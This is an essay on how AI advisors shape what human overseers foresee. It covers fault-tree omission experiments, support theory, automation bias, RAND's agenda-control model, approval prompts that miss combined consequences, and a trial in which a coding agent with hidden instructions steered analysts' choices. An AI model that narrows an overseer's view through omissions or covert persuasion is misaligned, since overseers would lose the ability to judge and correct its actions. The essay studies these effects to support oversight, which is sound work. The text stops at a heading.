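# When AI advisors shape what their human overseers are able to foresee

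## What does an AI advisor do to an overseer's foresight?

People oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they can step in before a system causes harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer is a person with the authority and duty to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does.

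Overseers need to know what an action will lead to, and often they cannot work that out unaided. They may turn to an AI advisor, a system that predicts the likely outcomes of the available actions. The advisor can be a separate tool or the same system whose actions need approval. It contains a consequence model, which maps actions to possible outcomes and their probabilities. In some tools this is an explicit simulation; in a chatbot it is whatever the underlying language model has learned about how things tend to turn out. Good advice can greatly extend an overseer's foresight, but it can also determine, without anyone intending it, which outcomes the overseer considers at all.

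Armed forces are keen to use AI advisors. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews the decision-support systems on offer to commanders, which include tools for battlefield awareness, planning and prediction, and proposals to forecast whether a course of action (a plan of attack or manoeuvre) would succeed. It urges caution about the forecasts. Forecasters can rely on weather predictions only a week or so ahead, even though weather follows known physical laws and is closely measured by many instruments, and neither is true of an enemy's choices. US Central Command nonetheless used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American operation against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval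 may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

A more everyday overseer is a programmer using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The agent may present a plan for approval before it starts. Because the agent wrote the plan, it is both the advisor and the system being overseen. People do read these plans. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command.

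### Listing, judging and choosing

A decision has at least three parts. Somebody lists what could happen under each option, somebody judges how likely those outcomes are, and somebody chooses. Formal human approval usually covers only the choice. By then the overseer already has a set of considered outcomes, meaning the outcomes they weigh when deciding, whether or not the AI advisor listed them. Approval procedures rarely cover where that set came from.

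The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, which compared software with staff officers at drawing up courses of action, show the division of labour between an AI advisor and its overseers. In the second round, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all ten would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, the organisers then wanted the machines to "help illuminate risk" too, which would give the software part of the job of judging options as well as listing them. By the third round, 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% for the humans, who took around 19 minutes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes the colonel in charge as saying that humans would still make the final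 decisions, but they would be choosing from options the software had written.

Most commanders would take the bargain for a menu that much better than the human one, and on these figures they would be right to. But a viability score measures whether a plan would work, not whether anybody has listed its other effects. The DASH simulation also could not fully represent weather, so people entered airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather was a blind spot, meaning an important outcome or set of outcomes that the consequence model cannot represent or does not report. The organisers could patch this one only because they knew about it.

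Approving an agent's actions has the same structure on a smaller scale. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps earlier, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, and now it asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted. An ordinary approval prompt shows only this last step, so the reviewer sees nothing wrong.

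In a test of four screens, 80 people made 960 decisions. With the ordinary prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the screen showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log, and 24.2% when it organised the same facts around a plain statement of the combined consequence. The statement's advantage over the log is uncertain (after adjustment, 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more), but the overall drop from 55.0% is large, and most of it came from showing people more information.

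The statements in that experiment were correct by design, but in real use a monitor has to find the consequence first. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. They note that a violation the monitor misses "never reaches the reviewer's screen".

### Omission, narrowed search and feedback

The simplest way for an advisor to affect an overseer's foresight is to leave a possible outcome off the list it provides. The overseer may then miss that outcome without having made a mistake.

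An advisor can also lead an overseer to stop searching for outcomes. An overseer who would have thought of a missing outcome on their own might not do so after reading a long, tidy list, because there seems to be no reason to keep looking. The overseer then foresees less with the tool than without it. Telling this apart from plain omission requires checking what comparable overseers come up with on the same case without the tool.

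Finally, acting on a forecast can change what happens. If a utility warns of a shortage at six o'clock, households may charge their batteries at five and bring the shortage forward. Scholars of finance call this performativity, meaning that using a model can change what it describes, often bringing it closer to the model's assumptions. Banks' risk models are one example, and they also left many firms with the same blind spots.

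AI advisors can also help people identify more risks. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams with AI help listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams without it. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026), a team told to look for what the AI had missed found 13 risks, while people alone found 11 and the AI alone found 4.

Psychologists have two older terms for ways an AI advisor can distort an overseer's foresight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias leads people to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants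 did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement. An overseer who reads "2% chance that a hospital loses power" before forming a view will probably settle on an estimate near 2%.

In the annotation experiment, the wrong suggestion was visible and could be corrected. Overseers can check a wrong recommendation against records, a colleague's opinion or common sense, and more careful overseers will catch more of them. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to check. An overseer can verify every item on a list, find them all correct, and still have no idea what is missing. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus' story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told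 that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Fact-checking the prophecy would not have helped him, because it was true but left out which empire would fall.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, suggests why reviewers fall into this so readily. Checking a list is a limited task with visible progress, while looking for what might be missing has no natural end. Siddique guesses that engineers put 60 to 70% of their effort into checking. A reviewer who thinks of an unlisted hazard may doubt it because the tool did not mention it. Existing standards for qualifying engineering tools are designed to catch incorrect output, so a plausible list with gaps does not count as a malfunction. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) are consistent with this, finding that software practitioners understand agents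 mainly through what they can see.

### Agenda control

Agenda control is influence over a decision that comes from choosing which options or outcomes reach the person who decides. Scholars of voting have long known that the person who draws up the ballot can have more influence than the voters. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe agenda control as one of three ways AI can reduce people's collective control over decisions.

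RAND's model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who determine the outcome whenever they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. For example, in a three-person committee that decides by majority (an illustration that isn't RAND's), any two members are decisive, so there are three minimal coalitions, each made up of two humans.

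Moon and Boudreaux call one pathway human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold deciding roles, as when software takes over the committee's routine cases and no person rules on them. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. If an AI gets a fourth vote and decisions require three votes out of four, there are four minimal coalitions, only one of them all human. The model has three metrics that measure this change: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones (which has risen from two to three), and their composition. Tracked over time, the metrics are supposed to show how far a group has moved towards a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

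Agenda control is harder to measure. If the AI has no vote but draws up the committee's shortlist, the voters still form the same three minimal coalitions, each made up of two humans. But even a unanimous committee cannot adopt a plan that the AI has left off the shortlist, so every coalition able to bring that plan about includes the AI. The metrics will capture this only if whoever applies them treats drafting the shortlist as part of the decision, which an organisation auditing its own approval process could easily forget to do.

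In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux said that the options an AI excludes "are just not there anymore". He proposed tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. The override rate seems a weak way to detect excluded options, because it covers only the recommendations the AI presented.

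Moon and Boudreaux's proposal for agency evaluations is more promising. Developers already test new models for capabilities, safety and alignment. Agency evaluations would add benchmarks for when an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes which alternatives reach human decision-makers. By June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" along these lines. Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes domains, but the committee with the AI-drafted shortlist would meet any such minimum.

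RAND's model is about missing options, but the same reasoning applies to missing outcomes. An overseer who sees every plan may still choose badly if a plan's description omits the one consequence that would have ruled that plan out.

### An invented example: cutting power in a shortage

Suppose an official must approve a rule that cuts electricity to some districts when supply runs short. All the numbers here are invented. Ten outcomes matter, including home dialysis machines stopping, water pumps failing, and mobile-phone masts running out of battery so that nobody can call an ambulance. The AI advisor lists eight of the ten. A reviewer working without the advisor finds each outcome with probability 0.6, so misses four on average.

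If the reviewer works independently and the official then merges the two lists, an outcome is missed only if it is on neither list. The tool omits two outcomes, and the reviewer misses each of those with probability 0.4, so 0.8 are missed on average. Now suppose the reviewer reads the tool's list first, and this lowers their chance of finding an omitted outcome from 0.6 to 0.1. The expected number of misses rises to 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, which is still far below the 4 expected without the tool. A single overseer is still better off with this tool, even after losing most of their own foresight, but every outcome they miss is one the tool omitted.

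The concentration matters once there is more than one reviewer. If reviewers' misses are independent of one another, the averages are as follows.

| Expected misses out of ten | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Tool, reviewers work independently of it | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Tool, reviewers read its list first | 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.46 |

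Unaided reviewers miss different things, so they fill one another's gaps. Adding reviewers hardly helps when they have all read the same list, because they are stuck on the same two outcomes. The tool's advantage disappears with two reviewers, and a panel of three would do better without it.

Siddique's model uses the same arithmetic with different inputs. An engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone starts from the list of a tool that finds 65%, and together they find 68%. Siddique chose the parameters behind that drop for illustration and did not measure them. By the paper's formula, the tool would need to find about 84% of hazards for the engineer to do as well with it as alone (the paper prints 74%, apparently an error). The break-even is lower in the power-cut case. A single reviewer is still better off with a list of six outcomes (3.6 misses), but not with a list of five (4.5 misses).

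The 0.6 may be the most doubtful number in the example, because it is right only if an independent reviewer finds the outcomes the tool missed as easily as any others. Those outcomes may be harder for everyone to find, and Anthropic's tests of an automated check on its coding agent weakly suggest this. Each of 1,053 paid testers came across one dangerous command while reviewing by hand, and the company ran the same commands through the check. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, about 5%. Six is a small count, and clicking through prompts is very different from thinking about a power cut, but the testers' misses overlapped with the check's even though they had no list to anchor them.

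*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a weak hazard-finder is worth having if it catches what people tend to miss, and that the danger arises when human and machine errors coincide. Independent foresight, then, is an overseer's ability to think of outcomes and judge their likelihood without repeating the tool's errors. Keeping the tool's list from the reviewer protects whatever independent foresight the reviewer has. The reviewer's chance per outcome was 0.6 in the power-cut example and closer to 0.05 in Anthropic's tests.

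## Do people notice what a forecasting aid leaves out?

An overseer can allow for gaps in a tool's list without knowing what is missing. The official in the power-cut example might never think of the phone masts, but could still suspect that the list of eight outcomes is incomplete and set aside some probability for others. Decades before AI advisors existed, psychologists tested whether people do this, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start.

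### The car that would not start

The diagram was a fault tree, a chart that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In the 1970s analysts used fault trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents, and critics worried that the trees left out some causes. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables that controlled them ran too close together.

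In *Fault Trees* (1978; reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked whether people reading such a chart notice that whole branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the figures. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief), plus a seventh labeled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

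Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Someone who noticed that branches were missing would add their share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". With those three branches removed, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%, but it received 14.0%. In the second pruned tree, it should have received 61.1% but received 22.7%.

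The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned version. Based on the first group's estimates, "all other problems" on the pruned tree should have received 44.1%, but the second group gave it 21.5%.

| Share given to "all other problems" | Full tree | Pruned tree | Correct share for pruned tree | Share if people forgot the missing branches entirely |
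|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages by taking the answers to the full tree, deleting the missing branches and scaling up the rest to 100%. It shows what students would have answered if they had completely forgotten the missing branches, including ignition. The first group's answers were very close to this. They gave 43.2% for the battery, 30.9% for fuel and 11.6% for the engine, compared with predictions of 43.2%, 31.6% and 12.4%.

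The mechanics made about a third of the full correction for the omitted causes, compared with 4% and 14% for the two student groups, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still gave unlisted causes less than half the share that other mechanics' answers implied. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later replication, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

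The "correct" shares are the estimates of a comparable group that saw every branch. Nobody checked them against breakdown records, so either group could be wrong about the actual causes of breakdowns. The experiment measures whether people's judgements change when the diagram changes.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. This matters more for oversight than misjudging the shares of different causes, because an overseer who underestimates the total risk could approve something they would otherwise have stopped.

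The amount of detail under each branch made little difference. People could estimate fairly well from a branch's name alone how troublesome it would look with all its causes listed. Splitting a branch in two had a larger effect. The same set of problems seemed to account for about 30% more failures when shown as two branches than as one.

### Support theory

Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a formal account of a wider family of such effects. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

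Each description, or hypothesis, has some support, written s, which stands for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that hypothesis A holds rather than hypothesis B is A's share of the total support:

P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a support of 3 and B has 1, the person gives A a probability of 75%. The two probabilities always add up to 100%. Problems arise when somebody breaks one of the hypotheses into parts.

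Brenner and Koehler describe the distinction that the theory relies on. An explicit disjunction lists its components ("the water pumps fail or the phone masts lose power"), while an implicit one covers them without naming them ("something else goes wrong"). If a hypothesis H consists of two parts that cannot both be true, H₁ and H₂, the theory holds that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The first inequality describes the effect of naming an event's parts, which may remind readers of cases they would have missed or lead them to give more weight to cases they already had in mind. The second describes the effect of judging each part separately, which can raise the total again. In ordinary probability theory all three quantities would be equal, because describing an event differently does not change its probability.

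An experiment on causes of death illustrates the size of the effect. Some participants put the chance that a death in the United States results from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The higher figure was more accurate, since disease accounts for about 92% of all deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide in the 1970s mortality statistics that Slovic and colleagues reproduce.

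The power-cut example, again with invented numbers, can show how this produces the fault-tree result. Suppose the official wonders which harm will be worst during the cut, and the AI advisor offers two possibilities, "dialysis machines stop" and "something else". Their supports are 3 and 2, so dialysis gets 3/5, or 60%, and everything else gets 40%.

Now suppose the advisor replaces "something else" with three entries: "water pumps fail", "phone masts lose power" and "something else". Their supports are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 4. Dialysis falls to 3/7, or about 43%, and the other harms rise to 57%, even though nothing about the districts has changed.

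The longer list also raises the official's overall estimate of the chance of serious harm. If "no serious harm" has a support of 5, the probability of serious harm is 5/10, or 50%, with the short list and 7/12, or about 58%, with the longer one. That matches the second fault-tree study, in which people with pruned trees thought breakdowns less likely overall.

Researchers have found that naming parts sometimes fails to raise support, particularly when the parts are unlikely. An advisor that illustrated "other harms" with two far-fetched examples might leave an overseer less worried than if it had given none. Support theory also does not predict which description will yield the more accurate judgement. Breaking up "natural causes" brought people closer to the truth. But Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing all the improbable ways buried nuclear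 waste could escape, and instead alarms it by showing how many there are.

### Forgotten, or counted under another heading?

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other problems": availability (people forget the omitted causes), ambiguity, and credibility.

Ambiguity means that the boundaries between categories are vague, so people can stretch the listed ones to cover the missing ones. A mechanic who finds no ignition branch might still think of a bad ignition coil and count it under "battery" as an electrical fault, in which case he has overlooked nothing. Credibility is how far people trust the tree. Readers who assume that it includes the main causes will conclude that anything missing must be rare, which would be sensible for most diagrams drawn by competent people.

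The difference matters because an overseer is still considering an outcome they have counted under another heading, and can act on it, but is not considering one they have forgotten.

The published figures offer some evidence on both sides. People's estimate of how often cars fail to start fell, but it should have stayed the same if they had only moved problems to other headings, since every problem would still count somewhere. Either forgetting or misplaced trust in the tree would explain the drop. Two other findings also suggest that people did more than move problems. The first student group's results almost perfectly matched what complete forgetting would produce, and knowledgeable people adjust better, since they have more causes to recall.

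However, if the mechanics had only forgotten the missing branches, their estimates for all the remaining branches should have risen by the same factor. Instead, their estimate for fuel problems more than doubled, while their estimate for the battery rose by less than a fifth. They may have counted some of the missing faults as fuel problems, though a missing ignition fault would seem to fit better under the battery. With so few mechanics, the unevenness could also be chance.

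The split-branch result is harder to explain by forgetting, because splitting a branch adds no new problems to the diagram. It could instead occur because people pay extra attention to the separate headings, as support theory allows, or because they start with roughly equal shares for every heading and adjust too little. Forgetting probably explains most of the students' behavior but less of the mechanics'.

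### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

The car experiments forced people to divide up 100 failures regardless of how much they knew. But an overseer can usually admit that they cannot tell what an action will do and ask for more time or information.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could decline to answer any question.

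The researchers picked details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment (1a), participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers used recorded wrong answers from the same model when they repeated the test (1b), and used recorded answers in the later studies too. In Studies 2, 3 and 4, some participants also earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

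| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

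With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer questions right. Across the three studies that scored accuracy, participants without a financial incentive were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with AI. Answering questions they would otherwise have skipped would not have reduced the number of correct answers, so people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. These experiments tested wrong answers to film questions rather than gaps in a list, so they only indirectly support the loss assumed in the power-cut example, where a reviewer who reads the tool's list first misses outcomes they would have found alone.

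In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, people with access to AI gave much worse answers than people working alone but were much more confident in them. Without money at stake, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 75.9 for people with AI and 29.6 for people working alone. With money at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In Study 2, people with access to AI consulted it on average for 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, down from 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They were no more likely to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten the incentive, which the instructions mentioned only once, so in Study 3 they put a reminder beside every question. "I don't know" and similar responses then rose from 2% to 8% of answers with AI and from 32% to 41% without it.

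The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies. Money and AI access seemed to have separate effects, and the effect of AI was far larger. People with both AI and money declined much less often than people with neither.

Under the payment rule, at the average rates in the table, a participant with AI would lose between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions, and one without AI would lose between 3 and 8 cents. A participant who declined every question would lose nothing.

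### What the film questions can show about better AI

Unlike most AI advice, the advice in these experiments was wrong almost by design. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly.

If an advisor is reliable, it could be entirely beneficial for people to say "I don't know" less often. Someone who cannot remember the colour of a uniform does well to ask a tool that is right 95 times in 100 and repeat its answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, the harm comes only from the AI's remaining errors, and whether it outweighs the benefit depends on how common and how serious those errors are.

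The researchers chose bad advice to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the results. Following the advice was not sensible in hindsight, but participants had to decide without that hindsight.

The procedure as described did not warn participants that the model was unreliable, and many would have known from experience that chatbots usually get simple factual questions right. Trusting it may have been reasonable, even though it turned out to be a mistake. Some may also have wanted to finish quickly, given the base payment of 30 pence, and used the AI's answer because it gave them something to type. The coders counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, so bored participants without AI could have added to the gap.

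The result matters for oversight under either possibility, because an overseer who trusts an advisor for usually being right is in the same position as these participants when the advisor is wrong. A fairer test would mix questions the AI gets right with ones it gets wrong, and measure whether people still decline the ones it gets wrong.

### From cars and films to oversight

Applying these results to an overseer with an AI-written list of consequences is an inference, because none of the participants was overseeing anything. The fault trees had gaps but didn't involve AI, and the film questions involved an AI whose errors were easy to see. An AI advisor's list can be fluent and mostly accurate but still leave out something important.

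The overseer will most likely leave too little room for unlisted outcomes, underestimate the total risk as a result, and be less ready to say that they don't know enough to approve. Professional knowledge should help, as it helped the mechanics. Higher stakes should help too, and an overseer who answers for a blackout has far more at stake than the ten cents in the experiments. But in the experiments, knowledge and stakes each helped only partly. Separate evidence addresses how experts behave when they work with AI agents on their own problems.

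A standard warning that the list may be incomplete would probably do little, since the students and mechanics had one in their instructions. Adding broad headings such as "communications failures" might do more, even with no detail beneath them, because people could judge a branch of the fault tree well from its name. But an advisor can only add headings that its consequence model contains. If the model doesn't include the fact that phone masts need power, a person has to supply the heading, and exercises that make people look for omissions are one way to get it.

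## Does AI advice narrow or widen what experts consider?

The people who answered the film questions were amateurs using a model that was nearly always wrong. Overseers are more often professionals using a capable system on problems they trained for. A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 is much closer to that situation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused, to analyse a data set with an AI coding agent and then recommend a policy.

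### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board had to choose between offering the service to every farm and ending it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

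Along the way, they had to make five decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026) lists the pairs of options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their results, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
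| Which farms the estimate covers | The whole membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to everyone |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about this, and none guessed, according to a German report on the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

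On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option that was, so participants who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time. The main estimate is the share who chose an option when the agent favoured it minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if 72% of the decisions followed the agent and the other 28% would have been the same regardless. The agent would have matched half of that 28% by chance, which adds 14 points to the 72 and gives 86%.

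The agent's side had much less direct effect on the final recommendation, where the gap was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent took on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Once an analyst has chosen the measure, the method, the farms and the weights, the estimate lands above or below the board's threshold, which largely determines the recommendation. An overseer who checked only the final decision would have missed the agent's influence on these earlier choices, a form of agenda control that doesn't require removing any options.

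Fifty people made 200 analytical decisions but only 50 recommendations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate direct effect on the recommendation. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which weakens the guarantee that nobody chose the analysis after seeing the results. It would be hard to produce a 72-point gap by choosing a convenient method, so the late registration matters mostly for the borderline result.

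### Whose judgement was it?

Going along with the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Both options were defensible, the participants were new to farming, and an analyst with no opinion can reasonably take a sensible suggestion. The agent was first to say which option it favored on 77% of the decisions, and the researchers think many participants had no view by then. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

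Indifference is a weaker explanation for participants who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more often than when it agreed. There must have been few such disagreements, because if the agent spoke first on 77% of 200 decisions, participants spoke first on at most 46, and the coin would have assigned the agent the opposing side in about half of those. A good argument from a human colleague might have changed their minds as often.

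Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People asked to justify a statistical method usually give reasons for the method and leave out who suggested it, and participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, so these results may not reflect self-deception. Still, someone who reads the justification later can't tell whether the analyst thought the matter through or borrowed the reasoning. The analyst's confidence doesn't help distinguish the two, since participants who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

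Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how closely people followed the AI's advice. With only 50 participants, nearly a third of whom had two years' experience or less, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit from expertise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) does report a benefit, based on 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's output.

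The two results are compatible. Expertise helps people find mistakes, and an invalid solution contains one. The farm project agent's argument for yield per hectare contained no mistake, but it left out the case for the other measure, which the agent seldom volunteered.

The agent also seems to have helped a great deal. Analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code 55% of the time and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 6% and 65 minutes for those done with it. These figures need more caution than the 86%. The trial randomised the agent's opinions, but all 50 participants had access to the agent, so randomisation didn't make them comparable to the people who worked without AI. Differences in skill or motivation could account for part of the gap, though it would take a large difference in skill to account for all of it.

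The trial measures how often analysts agreed with the agent, not how many options they considered. Any causal-inference specialist knows both ways to compare the farms, and may have weighed both before siding with the agent. The closest measure of range is the 39% of decisions on which analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, but even then they could have considered alternatives without mentioning them.

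### When the advice is a number

On the farm project, the advice came as an argument. Overseers will often get a figure instead, which can anchor their own judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI prediction beside each image. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

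A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice, and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The researchers fitted a statistical version of this formula, with separate weights for the expert's first estimate and the AI's.

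| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

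On average, the AI made the experts more accurate, but the results were less favourable where the estimate affects treatment. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that cut-off. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. An overseer who approves or refuses according to a cut-off could likewise make better estimates overall but slightly worse decisions in the cases where the advice changed the answer.

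The 38 cases, about 7% of all the assessments, are the study's measure of automation bias. Some of them probably had nothing to do with the AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and nobody in this experiment repeated the task without the AI's help, so we can't tell how many experts would have crossed the 25% line anyway.

The rise in the weight on the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48 is suggestive at best, for related reasons. An expert's second estimate and a good prediction both follow the true percentage, so they would be correlated to some extent even if the expert never looked at the prediction. The countdown also made first estimates less accurate, which could by itself shift weight towards the AI.

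A weight near a half may also be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a rational person gives roughly this weight to well-intentioned, independent advice, and that people usually give about 30%. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although by less. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, and people who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

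### Choosing differently from the same options

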